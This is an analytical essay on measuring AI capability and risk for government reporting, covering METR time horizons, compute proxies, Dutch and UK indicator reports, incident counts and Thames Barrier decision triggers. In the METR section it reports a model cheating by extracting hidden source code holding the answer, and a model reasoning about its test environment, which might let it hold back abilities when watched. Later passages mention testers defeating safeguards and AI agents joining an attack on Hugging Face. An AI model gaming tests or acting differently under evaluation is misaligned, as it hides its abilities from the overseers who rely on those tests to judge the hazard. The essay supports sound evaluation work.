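METR measures AI capability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length, in human time, of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate.

They assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a file that takes a person a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours or more. They paid professionals to attempt most of them and took the typical time of those who succeeded. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

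Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a system has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, its odds of success are h divided by t. For a half-hour task the odds are 4 to 1, a chance of 80%, and for an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, a chance of 20%. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

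The formula closely resembles Epoch's, but the difficulty of each task is based on how long it takes people instead of on the scores of other AI systems. Adding a new system therefore doesn't change the results of older ones, which can happen on Epoch's index. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, which is true on average but not for every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

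Hours form a ratio scale only for the length of tasks, so a system with a two-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. When Ho and colleagues compared time horizons with their capability score, they found that equal steps in the score corresponded roughly to equal multiplications of the horizon. Epoch AI estimated when it launched the index that a 5-point increase went with about one doubling. The same progress can therefore look linear in the score and exponential in hours, so a report that capability is "growing exponentially" partly reflects the choice of scale.

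The unit also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task. On a few real problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. For work of that kind, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, which should make the difference smaller, but employers should still expect the tasks AI could take over from experienced staff to be shorter than the headline figure suggests.

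Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on people, which is about as close as anyone can come to checking it against a known value. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so their time horizon should have been around eight hours. The method put it at about an hour and a half, which the researchers think is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. They may be right, but the one available calibration check doesn't confirm that the method measures accurately.

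The tasks also cover little of the economy. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that systems do worse on "messier" tasks. A time horizon is therefore better evidence about AI-assisted cyber attacks than about advice to patients or benefits decisions.

### One system, several readings

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its usual test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs, and the choice made an enormous difference:

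| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The right scoring rule depends on what officials want to measure. Copying the answer is a failure if they want to know whether a system can do an engineer's work, but a worrying success if they want to know whether it can get around restrictions. A single number can't measure both, so a careful report would give the usual horizon and the rate of cheating separately.

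Test software can matter just as much. Evaluators connect a model to a test through a program called a harness, which passes information between them and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

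| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the second harness than with maximum effort on the first. Both sets of results are legitimate, and ARC Prize plans to publish both for future models. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. Results from the other harness are closer to what paying customers can get from the model, so they are a better guide to the hazard.

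TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which was used for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the mistake of comparing the two scores directly. The improvement was large either way, but a government that published the first comparison would have attributed to the model a gain that came partly from the harness.

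These are examples of elicitation, the work evaluators do to draw out a system's full ability. OpenAI had already shown its effect in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A high score achieved without cheating shows that a system can do at least that much, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right settings yet. Evaluators can reduce this problem by spending about the same effort on each system. METR, for example, tries different setups on a small practice set before it runs the real tasks, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

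Systems may also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment. A system that does this could hold back its abilities or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR is mainly concerned about behaviour, because if future models show far fewer faults, testers can't determine from a pre-release test whether the models have improved or learned to avoid detection. Hydrologists have no equivalent problem, and better statistics won't solve it. METR thinks solving it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a government would have to negotiate or require by law.

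### Ceilings and revised series

Epoch's formula also explains why benchmarks quickly reach a ceiling, where they no longer distinguish between stronger systems. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a system with a capability of 165 would be expected to score 98.4%, and one at 175, 99.8%. Those ten points of progress, half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, would add less than 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the value of one question on a 50-question test.

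OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has reached the limit of what three tests can measure: ARC-AGI-3, a test of advanced mathematics and a test of exploiting software flaws. In January 2026, METR doubled the number of tasks in its test set that take people eight hours or more, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger set nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Officials most need the highest readings to be reliable, because those bear most on the risk of losing control.

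Raising the highest level of capability a test can measure means changing the test, which can change the estimates for earlier systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the organisation went from 170 tasks to 228 and made new estimates for the systems it could still run.

| System | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
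| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the older GPT-4 version in the old series and 59 times as long in the new one, although neither system had changed. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so they didn't contradict the earlier results, but the revision shows how wide those intervals were. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a separate statistical error that had affected its measurements.

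A government could still use a series of AI capability figures after the underlying test is revised, as long as it treated the figures from each version as a separate record. Comparing a 2025 figure from the old version with a 2026 figure from the new one would mix progress in AI with changes to the test.

### Counting computers instead

Officials who want a physical unit can measure what goes into AI. They can count the arithmetic operations used to train a system (its training compute), count chips by serial number, and measure a data centre's electricity supply in megawatts. All three measures use ratio scales with no upper limit, and a model's behaviour can't distort them. Each is a proxy, meaning that it measures capability only indirectly.

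Compute would be a good proxy if capability always rose with it in the same way. Within a family of models that share the same training method, it roughly does. Ho and colleagues use the formula

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The trouble is that b keeps rising. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

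Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their original scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap of about a year's progress by the leading systems at the time. A report that followed only training compute would have suggested that the hazard had fallen.

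Officials could try to correct for better methods, but nobody knows the right correction. Estimates of the yearly improvement range from none to a factor of 50. Suppose a government monitors every system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two years later, training an equally capable system might take the same amount of compute, 36 times less on the central estimate, or 2,500 times less at the top of the range. A fixed threshold could remain accurate or become almost useless, and officials could not tell which had happened from the compute figures alone.

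Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. The same trained Astra model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort. Developers can also pass on much of a large model's capability for far less compute by training a small model on its answers, a process called distillation. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their main estimate because distillation blurs the relation between compute and capability.

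Counting chips and power has another weakness: it doesn't show what the machines are doing. A data centre might be training a new system, answering millions of users' questions or standing half empty. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how capable the best system is, but better evidence of how many copies of it could run at once, which matters for both exposure and hazard. Companies build data centres long before they finish the systems that will use them, so a sharp rise can give some early warning and is a reason to look more closely, though a fall is not much reassurance.

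### Price indices and thermometers

Measurement can begin without a unit, as it did with inflation and temperature. A government may therefore be able to measure AI even if compute has units but drifts away from capability, and test scores follow capability but have no units.

When statisticians change the basket of goods used to measure inflation, they price the old and new baskets in an overlapping period and multiply the price ratios, a method called chaining. If the price of the old basket rose by 3% from 2024 to 2025, and the price of the new one rose by 4% from 2025 to 2026, the chained increase is 1.03 × 1.04 − 1, or about 7.1%.

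AI researchers can do something similar when some systems have taken both the old test and the new one, and Epoch's whole index depends on such overlaps. But chaining requires the old and new series to differ by a single factor where they join. When METR revised its estimates, the new figure for GPT-5 was 1.55 times the old one, while the new figure for the older GPT-4 was 0.43 times the old one, so no single factor could link the two series. METR simply placed its old figures for the three earliest systems next to the new figures for later ones.

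Inflation also has weights that come from outside the index. If households spend twice as much on food as on clothes, food prices count twice as much. Epoch has no such record to show how much mathematics should count compared with coding, so its weights depend partly on which tests happen to exist. An AI test score, unlike a price in pounds, becomes meaningful only after someone has judged how hard the questions are. AI measurement can still follow an agreed method, as inflation statistics do. A statistical office decides how it will update the basket before it sees the effect on inflation. METR, by contrast, acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing new tasks, and that the underlying trend it measures may have shifted slightly as a result.

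The history of temperature is a closer match, because scientists had to build the scale and the instrument together. The philosopher Hasok Chang traces that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The first instruments, called thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was warmer than another. To add numbers, scientists needed fixed points such as the boiling point of water, but they could not be sure that water always boiled at the same temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. One 18th-century thermometer had two boiling points, 204°F for water that had begun to boil and 212°F for water that was boiling vehemently. In the 1770s, a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found that the temperature of the steam above the water varied less and recommended using steam for the fixed point.

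Even with fixed points, nobody knew whether mercury expanded evenly between them. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that it did and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed when their makers used different glass, but air thermometers agreed well even when the air was at different densities, so he preferred air. Around the same time William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to define temperature by a theory of heat, which eventually gave it a true zero and made it a ratio scale. Chang argues that each imperfect standard was good enough to help scientists build a better one, which they then used to correct the first.

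AI measurement has developed partly as temperature measurement did. Researchers can put systems in a rough order, and Epoch has chosen two of them as fixed points. ARC Prize's two harnesses resemble the two boiling points, and publishing both results with clear labels is sensible until there is a reason to prefer one. Epoch could also apply Regnault's check by dividing its benchmarks into two sets with no questions in common, calculating the index from each and seeing whether the systems end up the same distance apart. If they did not, officials would know that the index was good only for ranking.

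Extending a scale beyond the range where it was checked can also produce large errors. Mercury thermometers could not measure the heat of a furnace because mercury boils. The potter Josiah Wedgwood instead measured how much pieces of clay shrank, then converted his results to Fahrenheit by extrapolating from a short comparison with ordinary thermometers. He put the melting point of silver at more than 4,000°F, but it is about 1,760°F. A time horizon of 270 hours, estimated from a set of tasks with few human timings beyond eight hours, could be wrong in the same way.

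The comparison with temperature fails in other ways. Temperature turned out to be one quantity with a theory behind it, but AI capability may be several. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges, whereas water doesn't change in response to the thermometer. And an AI test can be out of date within months, while scientists had more than two centuries to correct their instruments.

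A public body could still give its measurements firmer reference points. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems in its original series, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. An official laboratory could keep copies of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and store, and run them again each time it changed its tests or software. Because the models would be the same, any change in their scores would have to come from the new tests or software. The laboratory would need to add a stronger model every year or so, because old ones can fix only the lower part of the scale.

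## Indicator reports on AI that public bodies publish

Several public bodies already report on AI at regular intervals, although few of them run tests like METR's. Their indicators track what AI systems can do, how much people use them, what harm they have caused and what safeguards exist. In the flood example, the equivalents would be the height of the river, the number of homes on the plain, the repair bills and the flood doors.

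### Four kinds of indicator and their usual faults

The UK AI Security Institute has published one indicator of capability, the share of hacking tasks that AI systems complete. The best systems usually soon complete nearly all the tasks, after which the indicator can't measure further improvement.

*In het kort* (2025), a summary by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), charts worldwide downloads of AI chatbot apps, an indicator of use and exposure. People downloaded 630 million in the first eight months of 2024, or about 945 million a year at that rate. But downloads show access rather than dependence. Someone who installs three apps and abandons them all adds more to the total than someone who talks to a single app for hours every night. The total also leaves out chatbots that organisations such as hospitals build into their own software.

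The OECD's incident monitor, which collects reports of harm from the news, is an example of the third kind. Its main fault is that its count rises when journalists take more interest in AI, as well as when harm increases.

Indicators of safeguards often record that a measure exists, not whether it works. Dutch public bodies list their algorithms in a national register, and the entries are easy to count. But an entry doesn't prove that anyone has checked the algorithm, and the total grows when public bodies use more algorithms. The Dutch authority came closer to measuring whether a safeguard works when it tested nine chatbots sold for friendship or mental health. It found that they hardly ever referred a user in crisis to official sources of help, though the result covers only those nine products at one point in time.

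### The Dutch report and its nine pillars

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens publishes the report that most resembles Germany's monitoring report. In January 2023, the authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms and AI across all sectors. The department monitors how these systems affect public values and fundamental rights, and reports every six months so that organisations, politicians and the public can act before harm occurs.

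The early editions described risks without rating them. The first, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2023), came out in July 2023. For the second, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), the department used analyses by other agencies, its own observations and talks with more than 100 organisations. It gave a "cautious estimate" that the risks had grown over the past year and warned that the report could contain errors. It also sorted risks such as bias, cyber attacks and loss of control into a grid by cause and type of harm, without scoring them. The third, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2024), listed eight risks that stood out and nine things to do about them.

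By February 2025, the authority had added a control overview (*beheersingsbeeld*), a table that rates how well the Netherlands manages AI and algorithms. Each of its nine "pillars" has one of four statuses: on course (green), needs attention (light pink), needs heightened attention (purple) or insufficient progress (dark purple). The latest ratings are in the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

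| Pillar | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development and volatility of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Needs attention | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
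| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Harmonised, practical standards | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
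| Governance, risk control and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Five of the nine pillars kept the same status throughout. Supervision fell furthest, from the best status to the worst within a year. This was because the legal framework and its accompanying powers were late, and changes to the legislation had created uncertainty. Only the AI ecosystem ended higher than it started, which the authority attributed to investment and new initiatives.

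### What a colour rests on

The note under the table gives each colour a label but no threshold. Readers can't tell, for example, how many algorithms public bodies would have to register before that pillar turned from purple to green. The authority adds a sentence or two of reasons for each rating, which helps, but a second assessor could accept every reason and still choose another colour.

The authority gave the registration pillar its lowest status, even though the register was growing quickly, because registration is hardly ever compulsory and the register holds only some of the algorithms in use. An assessor would probably rate the pillar higher if they compared the register with its size a year earlier rather than with the number of algorithms it should contain.

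The pillar for public trust, attention and knowledge combines three things that can move in different directions. In the second edition, the Dutch Data Protection Authority cited a KPMG survey in which awareness of algorithms had risen from around 45% in 2019 to more than 70% in 2023. In the same survey, for the first time, more people thought algorithms were bad for society (26%) than good (22%). In February 2026 the authority still described trust as fragile but rated the pillar on course because of positive developments in public attention and risk management. Someone who gave more weight to trust could reasonably have rated it purple.

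The four labels also mix the pace of improvement ("on course", "insufficient progress") with how worried people should be ("needs attention"). A pillar could make good progress and still need heightened attention.

The standard also changes from year to year. The authority asks readers to view the overview in light of a transition in which AI needs better management every year. A pillar can therefore get a darker colour even if the safeguards haven't weakened. There is a case for rating this way, since safeguards that were once adequate may be too weak for today's AI. But it means that a change of colour may reflect a change in the safeguards, in the technology or in the authority's expectations.

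The Dutch authority also has an interest in some of its ratings. It judges whether the government has given supervisors enough powers, and in the same edition it asks the new cabinet to invest in supervisors' capacity. This gives it a reason to be strict about the government's progress, whereas German ministries have a reason to be generous about their own. That doesn't make the authority's ratings wrong, and the delays in the law are real. A test with two separate panels would show how much the ratings depend on who gives them, but the authority does not appear to have published one.

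The overview's larger limitation for a reporting cycle is that it rates how well risk is managed, not the risk itself. None of the nine pillars counts the people wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm, or the hospitals that could not work without an AI system. Even the first two pillars, on new technology and new risks, rate how well the country keeps up with them. In the German report, nearly all of this would belong with the response indicators. All nine pillars could turn green in the same half-year that a new model made fraud much easier. The authority also does not rank the risks it describes, so the pillars don't follow a list of priorities.

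### The "AI-Impactbarometer"

In March 2026, Dutch media reported that an "AI-Impactbarometer" had turned red (Visser, *AI-Impactbarometer op rood*, 5 March 2026). Techzine's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens waarschuwt voor AI-risico's* describes the barometer as a measure of the general state of AI governance and supervision.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP*, a news agency report, describes a barometer that is almost certainly the control overview under another name. The barometer has nine parts, and the number that were red rose from two to four in six months. Over the same period, the number of the control overview's nine pillars with insufficient progress also rose from two to four. Those four match the concerns about supervision, standards, registration and incidents in MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges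 government* (2026).

The overview's colour key does not include red, and the table has no overall score. Two of the nine pillars were green. The authority had mostly found that laws and standards were late, but a reader of the headlines could easily have concluded that it had measured a high level of danger from AI.

On a six-month schedule, a seventh edition would have been due around the summer of 2026, but the authority does not appear to have published one by early October. Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*, reports that the authority's budget will fall by €3.1 million (about 5%) to €56.8 million in 2027. The cut applies to all the authority's work, so it may not affect the report.

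### The government's reply and what followed

The Dutch government does not have to answer the report unless parliament asks. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Kabinetsreactie op periodiek AP rapport AI/algoritme risico's (RAN4)* (2025), an official's note to the responsible minister, explains that the parliamentary committee decides whether to request a response. The committee for digital affairs did so in April 2025, about ten weeks after the fourth edition appeared. The interior ministry's state secretary replied on 21 August, more than six months after publication, which is longer than the planned gap between two editions.

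The state secretary's letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), responds to four of the authority's general conclusions. He calls the periodic reports a good gauge that lets the cabinet sharpen its policy where necessary. But he does not mention the pillars or their colours, so he does not have to explain what the government will do about the two that the authority rated lowest.

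He was most specific about registration. Central government bodies had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and he was exploring whether to make registration compulsory. In February 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens rated progress insufficient and was still calling for registration to become compulsory for public organisations soon. The official who leads its AI supervision told the news agency ANP that some organisations were registering AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which face less strict rules. If so, the register could gain entries while becoming less accurate.

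On supervision, the state secretary promised to inform parliament in the autumn of 2025 and said that a law to implement the EU's AI Act was in preparation. Supervisors would then check whether they could carry out the law and what that would cost. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *AFM uit kritiek op AI-toezichtverdeling met DNB* (2026) describes one of these checks, by the financial markets regulator AFM, in June 2026. The AFM wanted a different division of powers with the central bank and thought the four full-time staff planned for AI supervision were too few. It also still needed an IT system through which firms could report incidents with high-risk AI.

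On chatbots, the state secretary pointed to coming EU transparency rules. The authority had asked for more research into the use of chatbots in therapy, and the state secretary acknowledged that no research was under way specifically on this use in mental healthcare.

The government was already working on registration and supervision before the fourth edition, so it's hard to credit the report with either. Its clearest effect was to make a minister put commitments and dates in writing, which parliament and the authority could then check.

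### The British trends report

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems itself, so its report, unlike the Dutch one, includes measurements of the hazard. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems since late 2023. The institute found that by 2025 systems completed an average of about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The report also covers biology and chemistry, software engineering, and some of the abilities a system would need to escape human control.

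The report uses an unusually direct indicator of how well safeguards work, which is how long experts take to get round them. The institute's testers defeated the safeguards of every system they tried. But for requests about biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The time also depends on the testers, who learn from each attempt, so a newer model may need better safeguards just to take as long to defeat.

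No law sets how often the institute must repeat the exercise, and the report is not formally connected to a national ranking. The institute works with the team that keeps the United Kingdom's unpublished AI Risk Register, which is close to a ranked analysis, so its results may well influence the entries. But the government does not appear to have published any rule requiring officials to revisit a score when the institute's figures change, and outsiders can't see how the report and the register affect each other.

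### The international reports

The *International AI Safety Report* has a much wider scope. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group of around 100 experts who write it, and some 30 governments back the work. The experts published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. They also published two shorter updates in between, one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. They added these because research was moving too fast for a yearly report.

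The experts review whatever research is most relevant at the time instead of repeating a fixed set of measures, so their report is not strictly an indicator report. It is useful for learning what scientists currently believe about AI-assisted cyber attacks. But two editions may cite different tests, so a difference between their figures is not necessarily a trend. The experts group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, without ranking them.

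In June 2025, the OECD introduced a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, a fixed set of measures. Experts place AI on nine scales of human ability, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to the full range of human ability. Using evidence up to late 2024, the OECD rated the leading systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

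The OECD's nine scales are easier for a minister to understand than an index on which GPT-5 scores 150, and they won't reach their ceiling as quickly as a set of test questions. But they respond slowly, because a system can improve a great deal within level 3 without its rating changing. The levels also give only a rank order. The OECD designed the scales mainly to help with decisions about education and work. None of them covers hacking or virology, so a risk analyst would want to follow those separately.

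Among non-governmental series, the *Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report* from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is the closest to a risk index with a published method. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covers about 50 models from developers in China, the United States and Europe. Concordia AI tests the models for both dangerous capability and safety in four areas (cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and combines the results.

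Combining capability and refusals in one score is sensible, since a capable model that refuses dangerous requests may pose less risk than a weaker one that accepts them all. But a single score can hide the reason for a model's result. Suppose, as a simplification, that risk is capability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests a model accepts. A model with a capability of 80 that accepts 25% scores 20, and so does one with a capability of 40 that accepts 50%. If someone found a way round both models' refusals, the first would pose twice as much risk as the second.

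### Why incident counts mislead

An incident count looks more like evidence of harm than any test score does. The OECD runs the best-known official count, which searches news articles around the world for events involving AI. The Dutch authority's winter 2023/2024 edition cited a 961% increase in a year. The authority suggested that the count rose because organisations were using generative AI more and because generative AI was receiving a lot of attention. It also thought the known incidents were probably only a small part of the total.

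Those explanations have very different implications, and the count can't distinguish between them. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in one year and journalists report 5% of them, or 50. The next year 900 happen, but journalists are more interested and report 20%, or 180. The count more than triples even though incidents fall by a tenth.

Changes in reporting rules have the same effect. Metro's *AI vergroot gevaren van phishing en cyberaanvallen, waarschuwt AP* (2026) reports that Dutch organisations notified the authority of 37,839 data breaches in 2024, almost 50% more than in 2023. The authority attributes the increase to a rule change that year, which allowed organisations to report several breaches at once, such as a batch of letters sent to the wrong addresses. In 2025, with no such change, notifications rose by only 4%, to 39,407.

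Reported takeovers of user accounts nearly tripled, from 607 in 2024 to 1,742 in 2025, while total notifications barely grew. A general increase in reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though organisations may have become better at recognising this kind of attack. The authority links the rise to more convincing phishing messages, which criminals write with the help of AI. The figures alone don't show how many of the takeovers involved AI.

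Incident counts also depend on definitions. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. A statistical office also has to decide what counts as one event. When about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, an office could have recorded one incident by counting victims or about 700 by counting attackers. Either rule works if the office applies it consistently, but changing the rule between editions could obscure any real trend.

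The Netherlands will soon face all of these problems at once. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that organisations often keep incidents hidden and are not preparing well enough for the coming duty to report some of them. Once the duty applies, the count of reported incidents will start close to zero and rise steeply as firms learn what to report. A minister who saw only those first few years might conclude that AI had become more dangerous. The pillar for sight of incidents could improve at the same time, since it is meant to reflect better reporting.

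Officials can estimate how many incidents they miss by comparing two independent lists. If a regulator knows of 100 incidents in a year, newspapers reported 60, and 15 appear on both lists, then the regulator knew of a quarter of the newspapers' incidents. If it also knew of a quarter of all incidents, the total would be about 400. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In practice, a scandal tends to reach both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Repeating the comparison each year would still help to show whether a rise came from more incidents or better reporting, which neither list can show alone.

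None of these reports has a published link to a ranked analysis of AI risks like the one between the German documents:

| Report | What it follows | Interval | Author | Link to a ranked analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch AI and algorithms report | Management of AI and algorithms, with cases and trends | Six months | Data protection authority | None |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Capability and safeguards, from the institute's own tests | None set in law | UK AI Security Institute | Informal, through work with the AI Risk Register team |
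| International AI Safety Report | Research on capability, risks and safeguards | About a year, with updates between editions | International group of experts | None |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Nine abilities compared with those of people | Trial version in 2025 | OECD and outside experts | None |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Continuous | OECD | None |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report | Dangerous capability and safety of models | Quarterly | Concordia AI | None; has its own risk index |

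## How an indicator is tied to a priority, and how often to report

None of the AI reports published in the Netherlands, Britain or elsewhere obliges a government to act when a figure reaches a particular level. To tie an indicator to a priority, officials have to settle four things before the figures come in:

1. a named risk, specific enough that people would recognise the harm
2. an indicator that moves before the harm does
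3. a trigger, which is a value of that indicator at which something must follow
4. a stated response, with a deadline and someone responsible for it

In the flood example, the council might commit to start building a flood wall once 2,500 homes stand on the plain. The number of homes rises before the flood damage does, so it gives some warning. Whether the warning is long enough depends on how long the wall takes to build. If it takes four years and developers add 250 homes a year, there will be 3,500 homes on the plain by the time the wall protects any of them.

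A report could instead print the number of homes beside the words "river flooding, high priority". The council would have the same information but no duty to use it. The Dutch control overview is an indicator of this kind, because the government has no duty to act on any of its colours.

Setting a threshold in advance makes an unwelcome figure harder to dismiss, because officials who would rather delay action have to explain publicly why a level they once considered serious no longer is. But they may choose the wrong threshold and then be stuck with it. Flood engineers and bank regulators have dealt with that problem in different ways.

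### The Thames Barrier

After the North Sea flood of 1953, engineers took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it. The Barrier is a row of gates that keeps storm tides out of London. The sea is still rising, so officials have to choose the Barrier's replacement long before it becomes inadequate.

Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, describe how the Thames Estuary 2100 plan works out when to choose. For each cause of flood risk, planners pick an indicator they can measure, such as sea level. They find the threshold at which the defences would no longer be good enough, list the possible works and estimate the lead time, meaning how long those works take to plan and build. The rest is subtraction:

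Decision point = date when the indicator reaches the threshold − lead time

Suppose high tides are 30 cm below the threshold and rising by 6 mm a year. They will reach it in 50 years, so if the works take 15 years, officials have 35 years to decide. If the tides rise by 10 mm a year instead, officials have only 15 years to decide. Ramsbottom and Reeder therefore consider the uncertainty as well as the best estimate when they set the decision point.

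One of the plan's thresholds is a limit on how often the Barrier closes. The Environment Agency closes it when forecasters expect high water to come over the river walls upstream. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, so too many would make the gates less reliable. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years of monitoring, puts the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The response is to raise the upstream walls, which lets the agency leave the gates open on higher tides. The limit was 70 in the 2008 draft, so even a threshold in a physical system can depend on engineers' judgement.

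The number of closures in a year is a poor early warning. Between the Barrier's opening in 1982 and mid-2020, only three years had more than ten closures, but one of them, 2013–14, had 50. If a single year's count had been the trigger, that stormy winter would have set off a major building programme. The Environment Agency has found no statistically significant increase in closures so far. It uses the projected height of the highest regular tides, which changes much more smoothly than the number of closures, to predict when closures will average 50 a year.

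The agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The indicators include river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people and homes at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. The first full update changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists:

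| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or improve the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The Environment Agency has changed the deadlines but not the required heights, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that the heights will stay the same even if the deadlines change again. A new projection therefore changes when the work happens, but not how high the walls should be. The longer planning time may matter most in practice, because 15 years before 2040 is 2025, only two years after the agency published the update.

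Not every indicator has such a clear consequence. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014) calls all ten indicators "triggers for change" and provides for an early review if one of them changes significantly, but officials must judge what is significant. The target for wall inspections is that at least 98% of the defences should be in their required condition. In 2021 the figure was 97.5%, and the agency prioritised the rest for maintenance. There was no new figure for public attitudes because the agency had cancelled its survey during the pandemic.

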